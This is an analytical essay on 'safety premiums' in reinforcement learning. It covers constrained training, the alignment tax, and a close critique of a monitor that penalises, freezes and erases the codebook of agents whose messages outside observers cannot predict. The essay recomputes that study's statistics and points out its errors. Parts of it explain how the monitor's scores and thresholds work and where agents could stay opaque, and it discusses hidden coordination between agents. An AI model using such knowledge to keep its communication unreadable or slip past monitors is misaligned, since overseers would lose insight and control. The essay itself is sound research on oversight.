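# Safety premiums and training stability: does oversight make learning agents more transparent but less capable?

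## How oversight enters training, and what a safety premium measures

A safety premium is what developers give up, in reward, learning speed, stability or computation, for a stated gain in the safety or transparency of a system they train. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, used the phrase for an experiment in which two programs learned to cooperate by sending each other symbols. A monitor penalised them when outside observers could not predict their behaviour from the symbols. The programs settled on plainer signals, and Liu described them as paying a premium for stable training. The phrase reflects an older and more general worry that oversight makes learning systems easier to check but worse at their tasks. Judging that worry takes some knowledge of how such systems learn, because an overseer can intervene at several points and any damage depends on the point chosen.

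### Reward, policy and exploration

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes this total, the return, as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The action with the highest immediate reward may not give the highest return. In Bista's example, a drone that relays phone signals gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd, but when its battery is low it gets more over the whole mission by leaving to recharge.

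An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, usually a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each action. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions whose results it does not know. This is called exploration, and an agent that stops exploring early keeps whatever habit it has at that moment. An agent learning the dice game Yahtzee can fall into many such habits. According to *Yahtzee* (2026), it can get stuck always chasing the upper-section bonus, or always chasing five of a kind, although better play exists.

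The common remedy is an entropy bonus. Entropy, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes as H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. With four actions, a policy that gives each 25 percent has the maximum entropy, about 1.39. A policy that picks one action 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent has an entropy of about 0.17. Developers multiply H by a weight and add the result to the training objective. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this penalises policies that have come to concentrate too much probability on too few actions. The Yahtzee developers held the weight constant at first, then lowered it steadily towards the end of training.

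An entropy bonus sustains exploration but does not direct it. *SAGE* (2026) derives this for language models by showing that the bonus flattens the whole output distribution by the same rule, without favouring any region. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the bonus acts independently of reward, so it also raises the probability of unlikely continuations that are wrong, and that its value depends on the starting policy and the task. The difference between sustaining and directing exploration matters for oversight too, because a rule that narrows what an agent tries may also direct it toward more useful behaviour.

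### Why several learners are less stable than one

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several learners in one environment, where each affects what the others experience. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the problem this creates. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should learn to play paper. But A is also learning, and once it moves away from rock, what B learned is out of date. Researchers call this the moving-target problem. An agent's expected return can fall even when its own policy stays the same, because the other agents have updated theirs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that, as a result, the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

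Shared rewards add a second difficulty, which Maisonhaute and colleagues describe with two agents that each earn +1 whenever either collects a resource. Suppose one agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as the other picks one up. The reward is positive, so training may strengthen the first agent's habit of walking away. Teams therefore show swings in reward even without an overseer. An overseer whose penalties change during training adds another source of variation, so anyone who blames oversight for instability needs a run without oversight for comparison.

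### Four places where oversight can act

The simplest intervention is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unwanted. This deters the act but does not prevent it. Bista notes that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than that, or if the designer scaled the penalty badly. The effect on exploration depends on how precisely the penalty targets the unwanted behaviour. Agents act almost at random early in training, so they constantly incur a broad, heavy penalty and may settle into doing very little before they have found anything good. A narrow penalty lowers the return of one behaviour and leaves the alternatives unchanged, so the agent tries those more often.

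An overseer can also record harm separately from the reward, as a quantity called cost, and set a ceiling on its expected total. Training methods usually turn the ceiling into a penalty that rises while the agents exceed it. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, argue that such penalties often suppress exploration, because they react to violations after the fact and leave agents over-cautious. But the penalty also falls when cost drops below the ceiling, which again gives the agents room to try riskier actions while cost stays below it.

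Restricting the permitted actions is blunter. An action mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent chooses, while a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent then gets no experience of the forbidden actions, and a restriction that is too broad may also rule out the best safe behaviour. But the restriction saves many trials where most actions are useless. Bista adds a condition that is easy to get wrong: the agent must learn from the action that the shield carried out, since otherwise it credits the outcome to an action that never happened. Timing also matters, because a policy trained with a shield may come to depend on it, while one given a shield only after training may never have learned to act safely.

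The last place oversight can enter is the learning process. An overseer can erase part of what the network has learned, or clear the optimiser's record of recent updates, so that an unwanted habit has to form again from scratch. A reset also destroys the results of past exploration, and Liu warns that too many resets wipe out what the agents learned about the task. Liu's system temporarily raises the entropy bonus after each reset, which drives the agents to search for alternatives to the solution the reset removed. This is a crude way of directing exploration.

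### The constrained problem and the price of cost

Of the four, the cost limit has the most developed mathematics, and it makes the idea of a premium exact. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost and d for the limit. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The usual way to train under the limit is to fold it into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

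L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) interpret the multiplier λ as a price. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem in which its reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost. After each round, training changes λ by a small step size η times the overshoot, C(π) − d. λ therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit d and falls, though never below zero, while the agent stays under it.

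Suppose a warehouse robot can learn three policies. Its return is the number of parcels it delivers in a shift, and its cost is the number of times it bumps into something. The last three columns give return minus price times cost.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Price 0.2 | Price 1 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | **8.8** | 4 | −14 |
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 7.6 | **6** | 0 |
| Creeping | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

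With no limit, Fast is best, with 10 parcels. A limit of 4 bumps rules out Fast, and Careful is best with 8 parcels. A limit of 1 leaves only Creeping, with 2 parcels. If each bump instead carries a penalty of λ parcels, Fast and Careful tie at λ = 0.5, where 10 − 6λ = 8 − 2λ, and Careful and Creeping tie at λ = 3, where 8 − 2λ = 2. These penalties equal the parcels given up per bump avoided, which is half a parcel when going from six bumps to two and three parcels when going from two to none. The premium is 2 parcels under the limit of 4 and 8 under the limit of 1, so a premium measured at one level of strictness cannot represent oversight in general.

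The robot can do better by mixing rows than by following any single one. If it drives Fast on half its shifts and Careful on the other half, it averages 9 parcels and 4 bumps, which just meets the looser limit. Mixing Careful and Creeping equally averages 5 parcels and 1 bump. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this is why the best policy under constraints may have to be random. However, the limit holds only on average, and every Fast shift still has six bumps.

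The example also shows how a limit can make training less stable. Suppose the price starts at 0, η is 0.1, the limit is 4, and the robot finds the best policy at each price. It first drives Fast, which is two bumps over the limit, so the price rises by 0.2 a round until it reaches 0.6. Careful is then the best policy, but it is two bumps under the limit, so the price drops back to 0.4 and Fast is best again. The robot keeps alternating between the two policies. It averages 4 bumps, which meets the limit, but its reward keeps jumping between 10 and 8. Bista describes the same hazard in general terms, saying that violations continue if the price reacts too slowly and that the policy becomes over-cautious if the price reacts too strongly.

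Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) point out a further gap for teams in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. When each agent chooses its own actions, the best policy under the best penalty weight can still miss the true constrained optimum. Part of the difficulty is in blending plans. If two robots each toss their own coin to choose a plan, they will often execute halves of different plans.

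### What counts as a premium

A safety premium is a difference between two training runs that are alike except for the oversight. Both must use the same task, algorithm and amount of training, and each must be repeated several times from different random starting points, because chance alone can make two runs differ. The difference can take four forms.

A safety premium can take four forms. Overseen agents may earn a lower final reward, or they may reach the same reward later. In Patel and Truong's robot speed tasks, a standard team-learning method called MAPPO reached an average return of 1,023 over roughly the first million steps, while a version with a learned penalty for unsafe behavior reached 881, about 14 percent less. The third form is larger swings in reward, either within a run or between repeated runs, which an unchanged average can hide. The fourth is extra computation. Liu reports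 that monitoring and resets lengthened training by 15 to 22 percent. Liu applies "safety premium" to several of these forms, including the period after a reset when neither the agents nor the monitor have a working code, so premiums can't be compared across experiments unless their units are stated.

A safety premium also needs to be reported alongside the safety gain. A monitor that doesn't change what agents do usually leaves reward unchanged, and agents can avoid accidents by doing nothing. Shmueli and Shperberg tested a penalty for lost units in simulated StarCraft battles. On one task, weighting losses and reward equally cut losses by more than half compared with a learner that ignored them, without reducing the number of battles won. When the penalty was five times as large, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. In Patel and Truong's comparison, the 14 percent slowdown came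 with a large safety gain. The worst average cost per episode during training was 855 without the penalty and 2 with it.

Patel and Truong also report a "feasible return", which counts reward only when the policy meets the cost limit. The ranking reverses on this measure, with plain MAPPO scoring 866 and the version that penalizes cost scoring 1,593. Both measures describe the same training, so whether there was a premium depends on whether reward earned by breaking the limit counts. Feasible return is all-or-nothing, and a policy just over the limit scores as badly as one far over it. It therefore works better alongside the raw return and cost than in place of them.

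The reversal suggests that the worry about oversight confuses lost reward with lost capability. If a courier has been speeding and the police begin to enforce the limit, deliveries per hour fall, but the courier drives as well as before. Bista makes a similar point about drone networks, where a method that earns more reward by draining batteries or breaking delay limits "is not actually better". Whenever the forbidden behaviour was itself a source of reward, successful oversight should cause some drop in reward.

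In the warehouse example, the loss caused by the rule can be separated more cleanly from the loss caused by poor training. Suppose the robot trains under the limit of 4 and ends up driving Careful on every shift. It then falls 2 parcels short of the unrestricted 10. The best it could have done within the limit was 9, so one of those parcels is lost because of the rule, and no robot with these three policies could avoid that loss, however well it learned. The other is lost through a failure of training, and a better method might recover it. Even this second loss need not mean that the robot has lost an ability, since it may not have found the right mixture. Capability has to be tested separately, for instance on tasks where the forbidden behaviour brings no advantage. In real experiments nobody knows the figure that corresponds to 9, so researchers have to approximate it with the best rule-abiding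 policy that any method has found.

### "Alignment tax" and "safety tax"

In research on language models, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used the word "tax" for the possibility that models made helpful and harmless would be weaker than raw ones. It tested a prompt that asked for such behaviour and found only a small tax, and the section heading also mentioned "bonuses", or possible gains. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses "alignment tax" for worse results on other language tasks after training on human preferences. It reports a drop of about 12.3 percentage points on one task collection under one of its reward designs.

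*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses "tax" more broadly, to cover any overhead in training cost or performance. The paper is concerned with adoption, since many developers would have to accept the method and an expensive one would put some of them off.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the term as the score on general tests before safety training minus the score after it. They attribute part of the loss to interference, in which updates that improve safety also disturb what the model already does well. Other possible causes they list include poor data and badly calibrated refusals. Their method estimates which directions of change would harm general ability and removes those from each safety update. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the average gain across safety and general tests from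 33.98 to 42.74 percent, which suggests that ordinary safety training had caused avoidable losses.

The terminology varies further. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measures how training a model towards one value shifts its behaviour on others, a side effect that may leave capability untouched. Liu uses both "safety premium" and "safety tax", the latter for the richness that agents' communication loses when they reduce their messages to a few predictable signals.

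## How the circuit-breaker experiment deters unreadable communication

The loss of richness that Liu calls a safety tax comes from a monitor called the Dynamic Representational Circuit Breaker, which interrupts learning much as an electrical circuit breaker interrupts current. When the two agents receive high rewards but the observers predict them badly, the software penalises the agents, then withholds their reward, and finally erases the code they were using. Liu labels the paper a preliminary version, and some of its formulas and descriptions are inconsistent with each other. These inconsistencies affect what the monitor punishes, so the numbers below include a check where possible.

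### A game in which cooperation always pays

The agents play a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Liu's variant, each round comes with a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and the payoffs depend on whether the digit is even or odd. The table gives each player's payoff and the sum of the two.

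| Choices | Even digit | Odd digit |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| One defects | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Both defect | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

When the digit is odd, the game is a true dilemma because defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. When the digit is even, the temptation to defect mostly goes away, since both choices yield 5 against a cooperator.

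But both agents train on the joint reward, the sum of the payoffs in each cell, rather than on their own payoffs. Mutual cooperation has the highest sum for either kind of digit. The design comes from an earlier system that Liu (2025) tested in *AI Mother Tongue* on a similar game without a monitor. That paper acknowledges that cooperation is the best joint choice whatever the digit, and its agents settled on it after about 200 rounds. The second agent also received the image and its label directly, so it could choose well without reading any message. If the 2026 experiment kept this arrangement, the agents could simplify their messages without doing worse at the task, and the game leaves little room for a premium in final reward.

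The payoffs also don't match the reported results. If half the digits are even, agents that always cooperate average (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, the highest possible average, but Liu reports about 9.0 for agents without a monitor. The payoffs in *AI Mother Tongue* would explain this figure, because mutual cooperation there gives each agent 5 in even rounds and 4 in odd ones, for a combined average of 9. The 2026 experiment probably used those payoffs. The calculations below therefore use 9, with a note wherever 8 would change the answer.

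### The message channel and its observers

The first agent, A, sends messages to the second, B, through a channel with 32 symbols. A neural network condenses what A observes into a vector of 64 numbers. A table called the codebook holds 32 reference vectors of the same length, and the system sends the number of the nearest one:

k = the j that minimises ‖z − eⱼ‖,

where z is A's vector and eⱼ is the j-th entry in the codebook. Training pulls the entries and the network's outputs toward each other, so each symbol comes to stand for a cluster of similar vectors. Liu chose this bottleneck because a monitor can count discrete symbols and compare their frequencies, which is much harder with raw vectors. The price is some lost information, and Liu restricts the method to tasks where agents only need to agree on categories, such as a route or a price, rather than exchange fine continuous signals.

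Each message in Liu's results is a pair of symbols, so 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages are possible in a game with two moves. In the 2025 system, a fixed rule translated each agent's message into its move, so the agents did not invent the whole code. A first symbol from the lower half of the codebook meant "cooperate". The most common messages in 2026 fit the same rule, since each begins with a symbol below 16 and accompanies cooperation.

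Eight small classifiers, called observers, predict B's action from A's symbols. Each starts from different random weights. Every round, the monitor picks three at random, averages their accuracy and trains only those three on that round's message and action. Every 100 rounds, it replaces one randomly chosen observer with an untrained one. Liu rotates the observers because agents learning against a single fixed observer may adapt to its particular weaknesses. The observers also learn at ten times the agents' rate so that they can keep up when the code changes.

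Rotating the observers also adds noise. Each observer takes part in three rounds out of eight on average, so a new one gets about 38 updates in its first 100 rounds. If it guesses with 50 percent accuracy while the other two observers in a round are always right, the average accuracy drops to 83 percent even though the agents changed nothing.

Liu's "accuracy" also needs interpretation. When three observers judge one action, the share who are right can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but Liu reports minimum values such as 0.035. Accuracy must therefore be either an average over several rounds or the probability that the observers gave to the correct action. Liu's formula for the observers' training loss favours the second reading, because it uses accuracy where such a probability would normally appear.

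Accuracy also depends on how much B's behaviour varies. If B cooperates almost every time, an observer that always predicts cooperation will almost always be right, whatever the symbols mean. A control observer that sees no messages would show how much of the accuracy comes from reading them. Liu's three experimental groups (no monitor, a single fixed observer, and the full system) do not include this control.

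### The collusion score

The monitor combines reward and accuracy into one number. With R for the joint reward and A for the observers' accuracy, the score for a single round is

s = R / (A + 0.1),

and the running score is a moving average,

S(now) = α · s + (1 − α) · S(before),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rounds fade. The 0.1 stops the score from growing without limit when accuracy is near zero, and negative rewards count as zero. During the first 50 rounds the monitor holds back its penalties, because observers that have learned nothing would make any pair of agents look suspicious.

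At a joint reward of 9 and perfect accuracy, the score is 9 / 1.1, or about 8.2. As accuracy falls, the score rises slowly at first and then steeply, reaching 15 at 50 percent accuracy and 90 at zero. A single very bad round can therefore dominate the running score. If α were 0.1, one round at zero accuracy would raise the running score from 8.2 to 0.9 × 8.2 + 0.1 × 90, or about 16.4.

The score rises with success as well as opacity because reward is in the numerator. Agents whose messages give the observers no better than even odds score 15 if they earn 9, but only 6.7 if they earn 4. This follows from Liu's target of high reward and low transparency, but agents can therefore raise their score simply by getting better at the game.

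In the abstract, Liu describes the score as a combination of three signals, but only one of them appears in the formula. The two missing signals are changes in symbol frequency and movement of the codebook vectors. Liu measures the frequency changes with a standard statistic, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The monitor uses this statistic to sort training into phases, for example to tell a settled code from one that keeps changing.

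### From a moving threshold to an erased codebook

The agents lose reward when the score exceeds the penalty threshold, tp, and lose the code they use to communicate when it exceeds the shuffle threshold, ts. Liu describes four interventions in order of severity.

**Moving threshold.** The shuffle threshold changes with accuracy:

ts = base × (1 − 0.5 × A).

With a base of 18, the threshold ts is 18 when the observers are always wrong and 9 when they are always right. It therefore falls as the agents become easier to predict, which is odd for a rule that Liu introduces to stop agents from exploiting low transparency. The rule still catches opaque agents because the collusion score usually changes faster than the threshold. Liu describes the trigger in two ways, as the collusion score passing ts and as accumulated shifts in symbol frequency passing it. The first reading is more likely because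 a single frequency comparison cannot exceed 1 on this statistic, while the bases Liu tried run from 5 to 25.

**Penalty on the advantage.** The agents learn by a method called advantage actor-critic. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus this prediction. A positive advantage makes the chosen action more likely, a negative one less likely. Liu adds to the advantage the term

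−2.5 × S / tp,

which is −2.5 when the score is exactly at the threshold. The critic still trains on the original reward. If it learned to expect the penalty too, the subtraction would cancel out.

The penalty depends mostly on the running score and only slightly on the message just sent. Bista warns against confusing a penalty with a baseline, a number subtracted from every outcome regardless of the action. A baseline c leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the baseline's expected effect is c · Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = c · ∇Σ π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Most of Liu's penalty acts like a baseline. With α at 0.1 and tp at 12, a message that leaves observers at 50 percent receives a penalty only about 0.14 higher than a perfectly readable one, out of a total near 2.5.

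A baseline can still affect exploration. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a single learner to choose between three actions that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. They set the baseline half a point below or above the value that minimizes noise in the updates, so the updates were equally noisy in both cases. With the lower baseline, some runs got stuck on the action that paid 0.7. With the higher one, all fifteen runs found the best action, though sometimes slowly. Most rewards fall below a high baseline, so training keeps lowering the probability of whatever action the learner just took. Liu's penalty has the same form as a raised baseline, so it probably keeps the agents trying different messages for longer while steering them only weakly toward readable ones.

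When the score passes the penalty threshold, the agents also receive a penalty that grows with the overshoot, and their reward is frozen at 0.1 for the next 15 rounds, whatever they do. The monitor can't start a new freeze for another 20 rounds after that. Liu chose 0.1 rather than zero so that the agents keep a weak learning signal and don't drift at random, and says that it keeps the advantage "small but strictly negative". With a critic that expects 9, however, the advantage during a freeze is 0.1 − 9 = −8.9, about as bad as mutual defection. This advantage is the same for every message, so the agents can't learn from the freeze itself which messages would be acceptable.

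If agents triggered a new freeze as soon as the monitor allowed, they would average (15 × 0.1 + 20 × 9) / 35, or about 5.2. Liu's strictest regime averaged 5.5, so near-continuous freezing could account for most of its loss.

Above the shuffle threshold, the monitor overwrites all 32 codebook vectors with small random numbers, rather than just reordering them as the name "shuffle" suggests. It also clears the memory of Adam, the algorithm that turns learning signals into changes to the network. These steps destroy learned behaviour. The monitor then increases exploration by raising the entropy bonus for the next 30 rounds. Any pressure toward readable codes has to come from the score once the agents have begun to relearn.

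Liu's explanation of the Adam reset is partly backwards. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and each update is roughly m / √v times the learning rate. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them upward by an amount that depends on t, the number of steps so far. Liu resets t along with m and v, arguing that an old t would make the first updates after a shuffle too small. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) shows the opposite for a sudden large rise in the gradient, which swamps the old averages and so has the same effect as clearing them. With the usual settings, the first new gradient g gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². If t is already large, the correction does almost nothing, so the update is 0.1 / √0.001, or about 3.2 times its intended size. Resetting t brings the update back to the intended size, so the reset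 is sensible, but because it restrains the first steps rather than amplifying them.

Clearing an optimiser's memory does not always harm learning. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that full resets often helped on 12 randomly chosen Atari games. In *Adam on Local Time*, agents that learned ten Atari games reached 28.8 percent of human-level performance with ordinary Adam, 23.5 percent with regular full resets, and 65.7 percent when only Adam's step count, t, was reset. None of these resets deleted a shared code. The disruption after one of Liu's shuffles probably comes more from losing the codebook than from losing the optimiser's memory, but Liu did not test the interventions separately and lists such tests as future work.

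### What the thresholds allow

Liu highlights three settings, with penalty thresholds of 12, 7.5 and 3 and shuffle bases of 18, 11 and 5. The following results are for agents that earn 9 at the loosest setting.

| Observer accuracy | Score | Shuffle threshold (base 18) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2 | 9.0 | no action |
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.9 | no action |
| 65% | 12.0 | 12.2 | at the penalty threshold |
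| 50% | 15.0 | 13.5 | penalty and shuffle |

This setting separates readable from unreadable agents, as Liu intended. But the penalty begins when accuracy drops below 65 percent and the shuffle when it drops below about 63 percent, so agents whose readability declines steadily get little warning before they lose their code. A brief dip may still bring a penalty or a shuffle, depending on α. The moving threshold also removes any benefit from raising accuracy above about 90 percent, because the score is 91 percent of the shuffle threshold at both 90 and 100 percent accuracy.

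The stricter settings trigger the circuit breaker for all agents that cooperate, including perfectly readable ones. For perfectly readable agents, the score is the joint reward divided by 1.1, so each threshold effectively caps their joint reward.

| Penalty threshold / shuffle base | Shuffle threshold at 100% accuracy | Most they can earn without a penalty | Most they can earn without a shuffle |
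|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 18 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| 7.5 / 11 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 3 / 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Agents that always cooperate and earn 9 stay under both caps only in the top row. At the middle setting they incur the penalty and the shuffle even if every observer predicts them perfectly. This result depends on the payoffs, which are uncertain. With an average of 8, the agents would score 7.3 and escape the penalty but not the shuffle. At the strictest setting, even agents that act at random score too high. Two agents that toss coins earn 4 on average, and with observers predicting them correctly half the time, they score 4 / 0.6, or 6.7, more than twice the penalty threshold. To stay under that threshold for long, the agents would have to defect together in most rounds.

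Moving from the loosest to the strictest setting changes what the monitor punishes, from success with unreadable messages to success of any kind. A fall in reward at the strict settings is therefore not evidence that readable communication lowers reward, because readable messages would not have prevented the fall.

Choosing the thresholds is supposed to be partly automatic. The monitor records how much rewards and symbol frequencies vary in the first 50 rounds and uses that as a baseline. Training counts as having collapsed when the variance of the reward exceeds 80 percent of its initial value, and the code counts as stable when its frequency shifts fall below half their initial average. Liu writes that these ratios also govern tp and ts but gives no formula for deriving them. Liu reports that the outcome is very sensitive to the calibration and calls the boundary between successful oversight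 and collapse "razor-thin".

### The deterrence inequality

Liu justifies the length of the freeze with what the paper calls an economic deterrence inequality:

E[R(CC)] − (penalty + suppression cost) < E[R(DD)].

R(CC) is the reward for mutual cooperation, which Liu equates with collusion, and R(DD) is the reward for mutual defection. The suppression cost is the reward expected from competitive play multiplied by K, the number of frozen rounds. Liu presents the inequality as a calibration target, not a guarantee. Liu set K to 15 after preliminary trials.

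If competitive play means mutual defection, which has a stated payoff of 0, the suppression cost is 15 × 0 = 0. The freeze then contributes nothing to deterrence in the formula, and the inequality holds only if the penalty alone exceeds the 8 or 9 that cooperation earns. But cooperating agents actually lose the reward they would have received without the freeze, about 15 × (9 − 0.1) = 133.5. With that figure, the inequality holds easily, even without a penalty.

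A large loss deters a behaviour only if learning connects the two. Liu trains the critic to predict the joint reward of the current round. If the outcome compared with that prediction also covers only the current round, a freeze in the next 15 rounds never counts against the message that triggered it. The agents may still change their code because the freeze and the shuffle disrupt it, without taking the threat of a freeze into account.

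The inequality also compares the wrong alternatives. If it held, cooperating under punishment would be worse than defecting, so agents that responded to this incentive would stop cooperating. Liu wants them to keep cooperating but use messages that outsiders can read, an option the formula doesn't include.

Research on collusion between language-model agents defines it by harm to somebody or to a shared goal. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a group collusive if its choices push the intended joint objective below the level it reaches without collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "self-interested" collusive actions with "socially beneficial" ones. Liu's game has only two players, their joint reward is the goal, and mutual cooperation maximises it, so cooperating agents do not collude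 by the definition in *Colosseum*, however obscure their messages. Liu's monitor detects successful coordination that observers predict poorly. That may be worth deterring where hidden coordination could hurt third parties, but this experiment does not include such harm.

A condition that fits Liu's aim would compare two pairs of agents that both cooperate, one with readable messages and one without. Both earn the same reward R from the game. Let L be the loss from an intervention, q the chance per round that readable agents trigger it and p the chance for unreadable ones. Readable messages are then the better choice when

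R − qL > R − pL,

which reduces to p > q. Because secrecy earns nothing extra in this game, the size of the punishment drops out, and all that matters is whether unreadable agents trigger it more often. At the loosest setting they do, since agents that observers predict perfectly have a score of 8.2 and stay below both thresholds. At the strictest setting both pairs exceed the thresholds whenever the monitor is ready to act, so p and q are nearly equal. Opaque agents still pay somewhat more there, because the penalties grow with the score, but the freeze and the shuffle hit both pairs alike.

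## What the circuit-breaker experiment found, and whether it shows a premium

At the setting Liu recommends, with a penalty threshold of 12 and a shuffle base of 18, agents under the circuit breaker earned almost exactly as much as agents with no monitor. At the strict setting they earned 39 percent less. Liu trained each group in five runs from different random starting points and averaged the joint reward over the last 300 rounds of each run.

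| Group | Mean joint reward | Standard deviation between runs | Change from no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 9.007 | 0.054 | – |
| Fixed monitor | 9.037 | 0.025 | +0.3% |
| Circuit breaker, recommended setting | 8.996 | 0.087 | −0.1% |
| Circuit breaker, strict setting | 5.512 | 0.179 | −38.8% |

The fixed monitor has a single observer and thresholds that never move. Neither it nor the circuit breaker at the recommended setting changed reward by a statistically detectable amount, but Liu draws opposite conclusions from the two results. In the abstract, Liu says static monitoring "fails" because reward did not drop significantly, but credits the circuit breaker with "preserving" reward. Liu argues that the circuit breaker targets the opacity of coordination, not productivity. That is a fair defence, but it applies equally to the fixed monitor. Reward alone can't show which monitor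 worked, so the case for the circuit breaker depends on whether the agents became easier to read.

### Recomputing the tests

Liu compares the groups with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n).

Here m is a group's mean, s is its standard deviation between runs, and n is the number of runs, which is five. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ. For the first two comparisons below, the published means and standard deviations give t values about a tenth larger than those Liu reports. Both match if Liu divided the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four when calculating the standard deviations, as some common software does by default. The recomputed columns assume this.

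| Comparison | Reported t | Recomputed t | Reported p | Recomputed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor and fixed monitor | −1.015 | −1.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| No monitor and strict setting | 37.389 | 37.39 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| No monitor and circuit breaker | −0.185 | 0.21 | 0.854 | 0.84 |
| Fixed monitor and circuit breaker | 4.215 | 0.91 | < 0.001 | 0.41 |

The wrong sign in the third row doesn't matter much, but the error in the last row does. Liu calls this result the most critical of the comparisons and explains that it uses 1.000, the swing in reward from round to round, as the circuit breaker's deviation instead of 0.087, the spread between runs. But a larger deviation makes t smaller, and with 1.000 and five runs, t falls below 0.1. Even if every round counted as an independent observation, a difference of 0.041 would need more than 10,000 rounds per group to reach 4.215, and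 the last 300 rounds of five runs supply 1,500. Liu also concludes from the test that the two monitors produce different dynamics despite similar rewards, but a t-test compares averages, so it could not have shown this.

The equivalence test has a similar problem. A non-significant difference does not establish that two groups are the same, because the data may be too noisy to show a difference. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Liu set the margin at 0.2 points of reward, got p = 0.412 for the unmonitored and fixed-monitor groups, and concluded that they "cannot be considered equivalent". But the observed difference is 0.030 with a standard error of about 0.030, so the margin is more than five standard errors from the observed difference. That gives p of about 0.001, which makes the groups equivalent by Liu's own standard.

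The corrected result would have supported the argument that fixed monitoring did not affect the agents' reward. The same calculation comparing the circuit-breaker and unmonitored groups gives p of about 0.004, so those groups are equivalent too. The 95 percent confidence interval for the premium runs from a gain of 1.2 percent to a loss of 1.5 percent.

Two more claims in the paper lack support in its results. Liu writes that the fixed monitor significantly reduced reward (p < 0.05), but the mean reward under that monitor was slightly higher than the unmonitored group's. Liu also reports that episodes of covert collusion were shorter under the circuit breaker (p < 0.001), but gives no episode lengths for either group.

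### Why all three groups earn about nine

Three groups with nearly the same reward could mean that oversight was cheap, or that the game left no room for it to be expensive. The second explanation fits better. The averages match the payoffs in *AI Mother Tongue*, where mutual cooperation earns 10 or 8, better than those stated in 2026, where it earns 10 or 6. (In *AI Mother Tongue* Liu also remarks that mutual cooperation earns 3 + 3 = 6, so the confusion between the two versions goes back to 2025.)

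The round-to-round deviation of 1.000 settles the matter more firmly than the means do. Suppose the possible joint rewards x are 10, 8 and various numbers below 8. Then (x − 8)(x − 10) is never negative, and averaging it over all rounds shows that the variance is at least

(m − 8)(10 − m),

where m is the mean. At a mean of 9 the variance is at least 1, and so is the standard deviation. Under the payoffs stated in 2026 the corresponding limit is (9 − 6)(10 − 9) = 3, which makes the smallest possible deviation 1.73. A deviation of 1.000 is therefore impossible under the stated payoffs and exactly the minimum under the earlier ones. Agents reach that minimum only by cooperating in practically every round.

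The deviation of 1.000 comes from the alternation between payoffs of 10 and 8, which the unmonitored agents also experienced, rather than from the 15-round freezes to which Liu attributes it. A single freeze in the last 300 rounds of one of the five runs would have lowered the group's mean to about 8.91 and raised the deviation to about 1.33. Either no freezes occurred in those rounds or Liu recorded the payoffs before applying the freezes.

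It also conflicts with another reported test. Liu compared variances with Levene's test and found significantly more variation under the circuit breaker (F = 12.34, p < 0.001). If the circuit breaker's deviation is already the smallest that a mean of 9 allows, the other groups' deviations cannot have been noticeably smaller. The test may cover a longer period of training that included freezes, but Liu doesn't give the variances or say which rounds it included.

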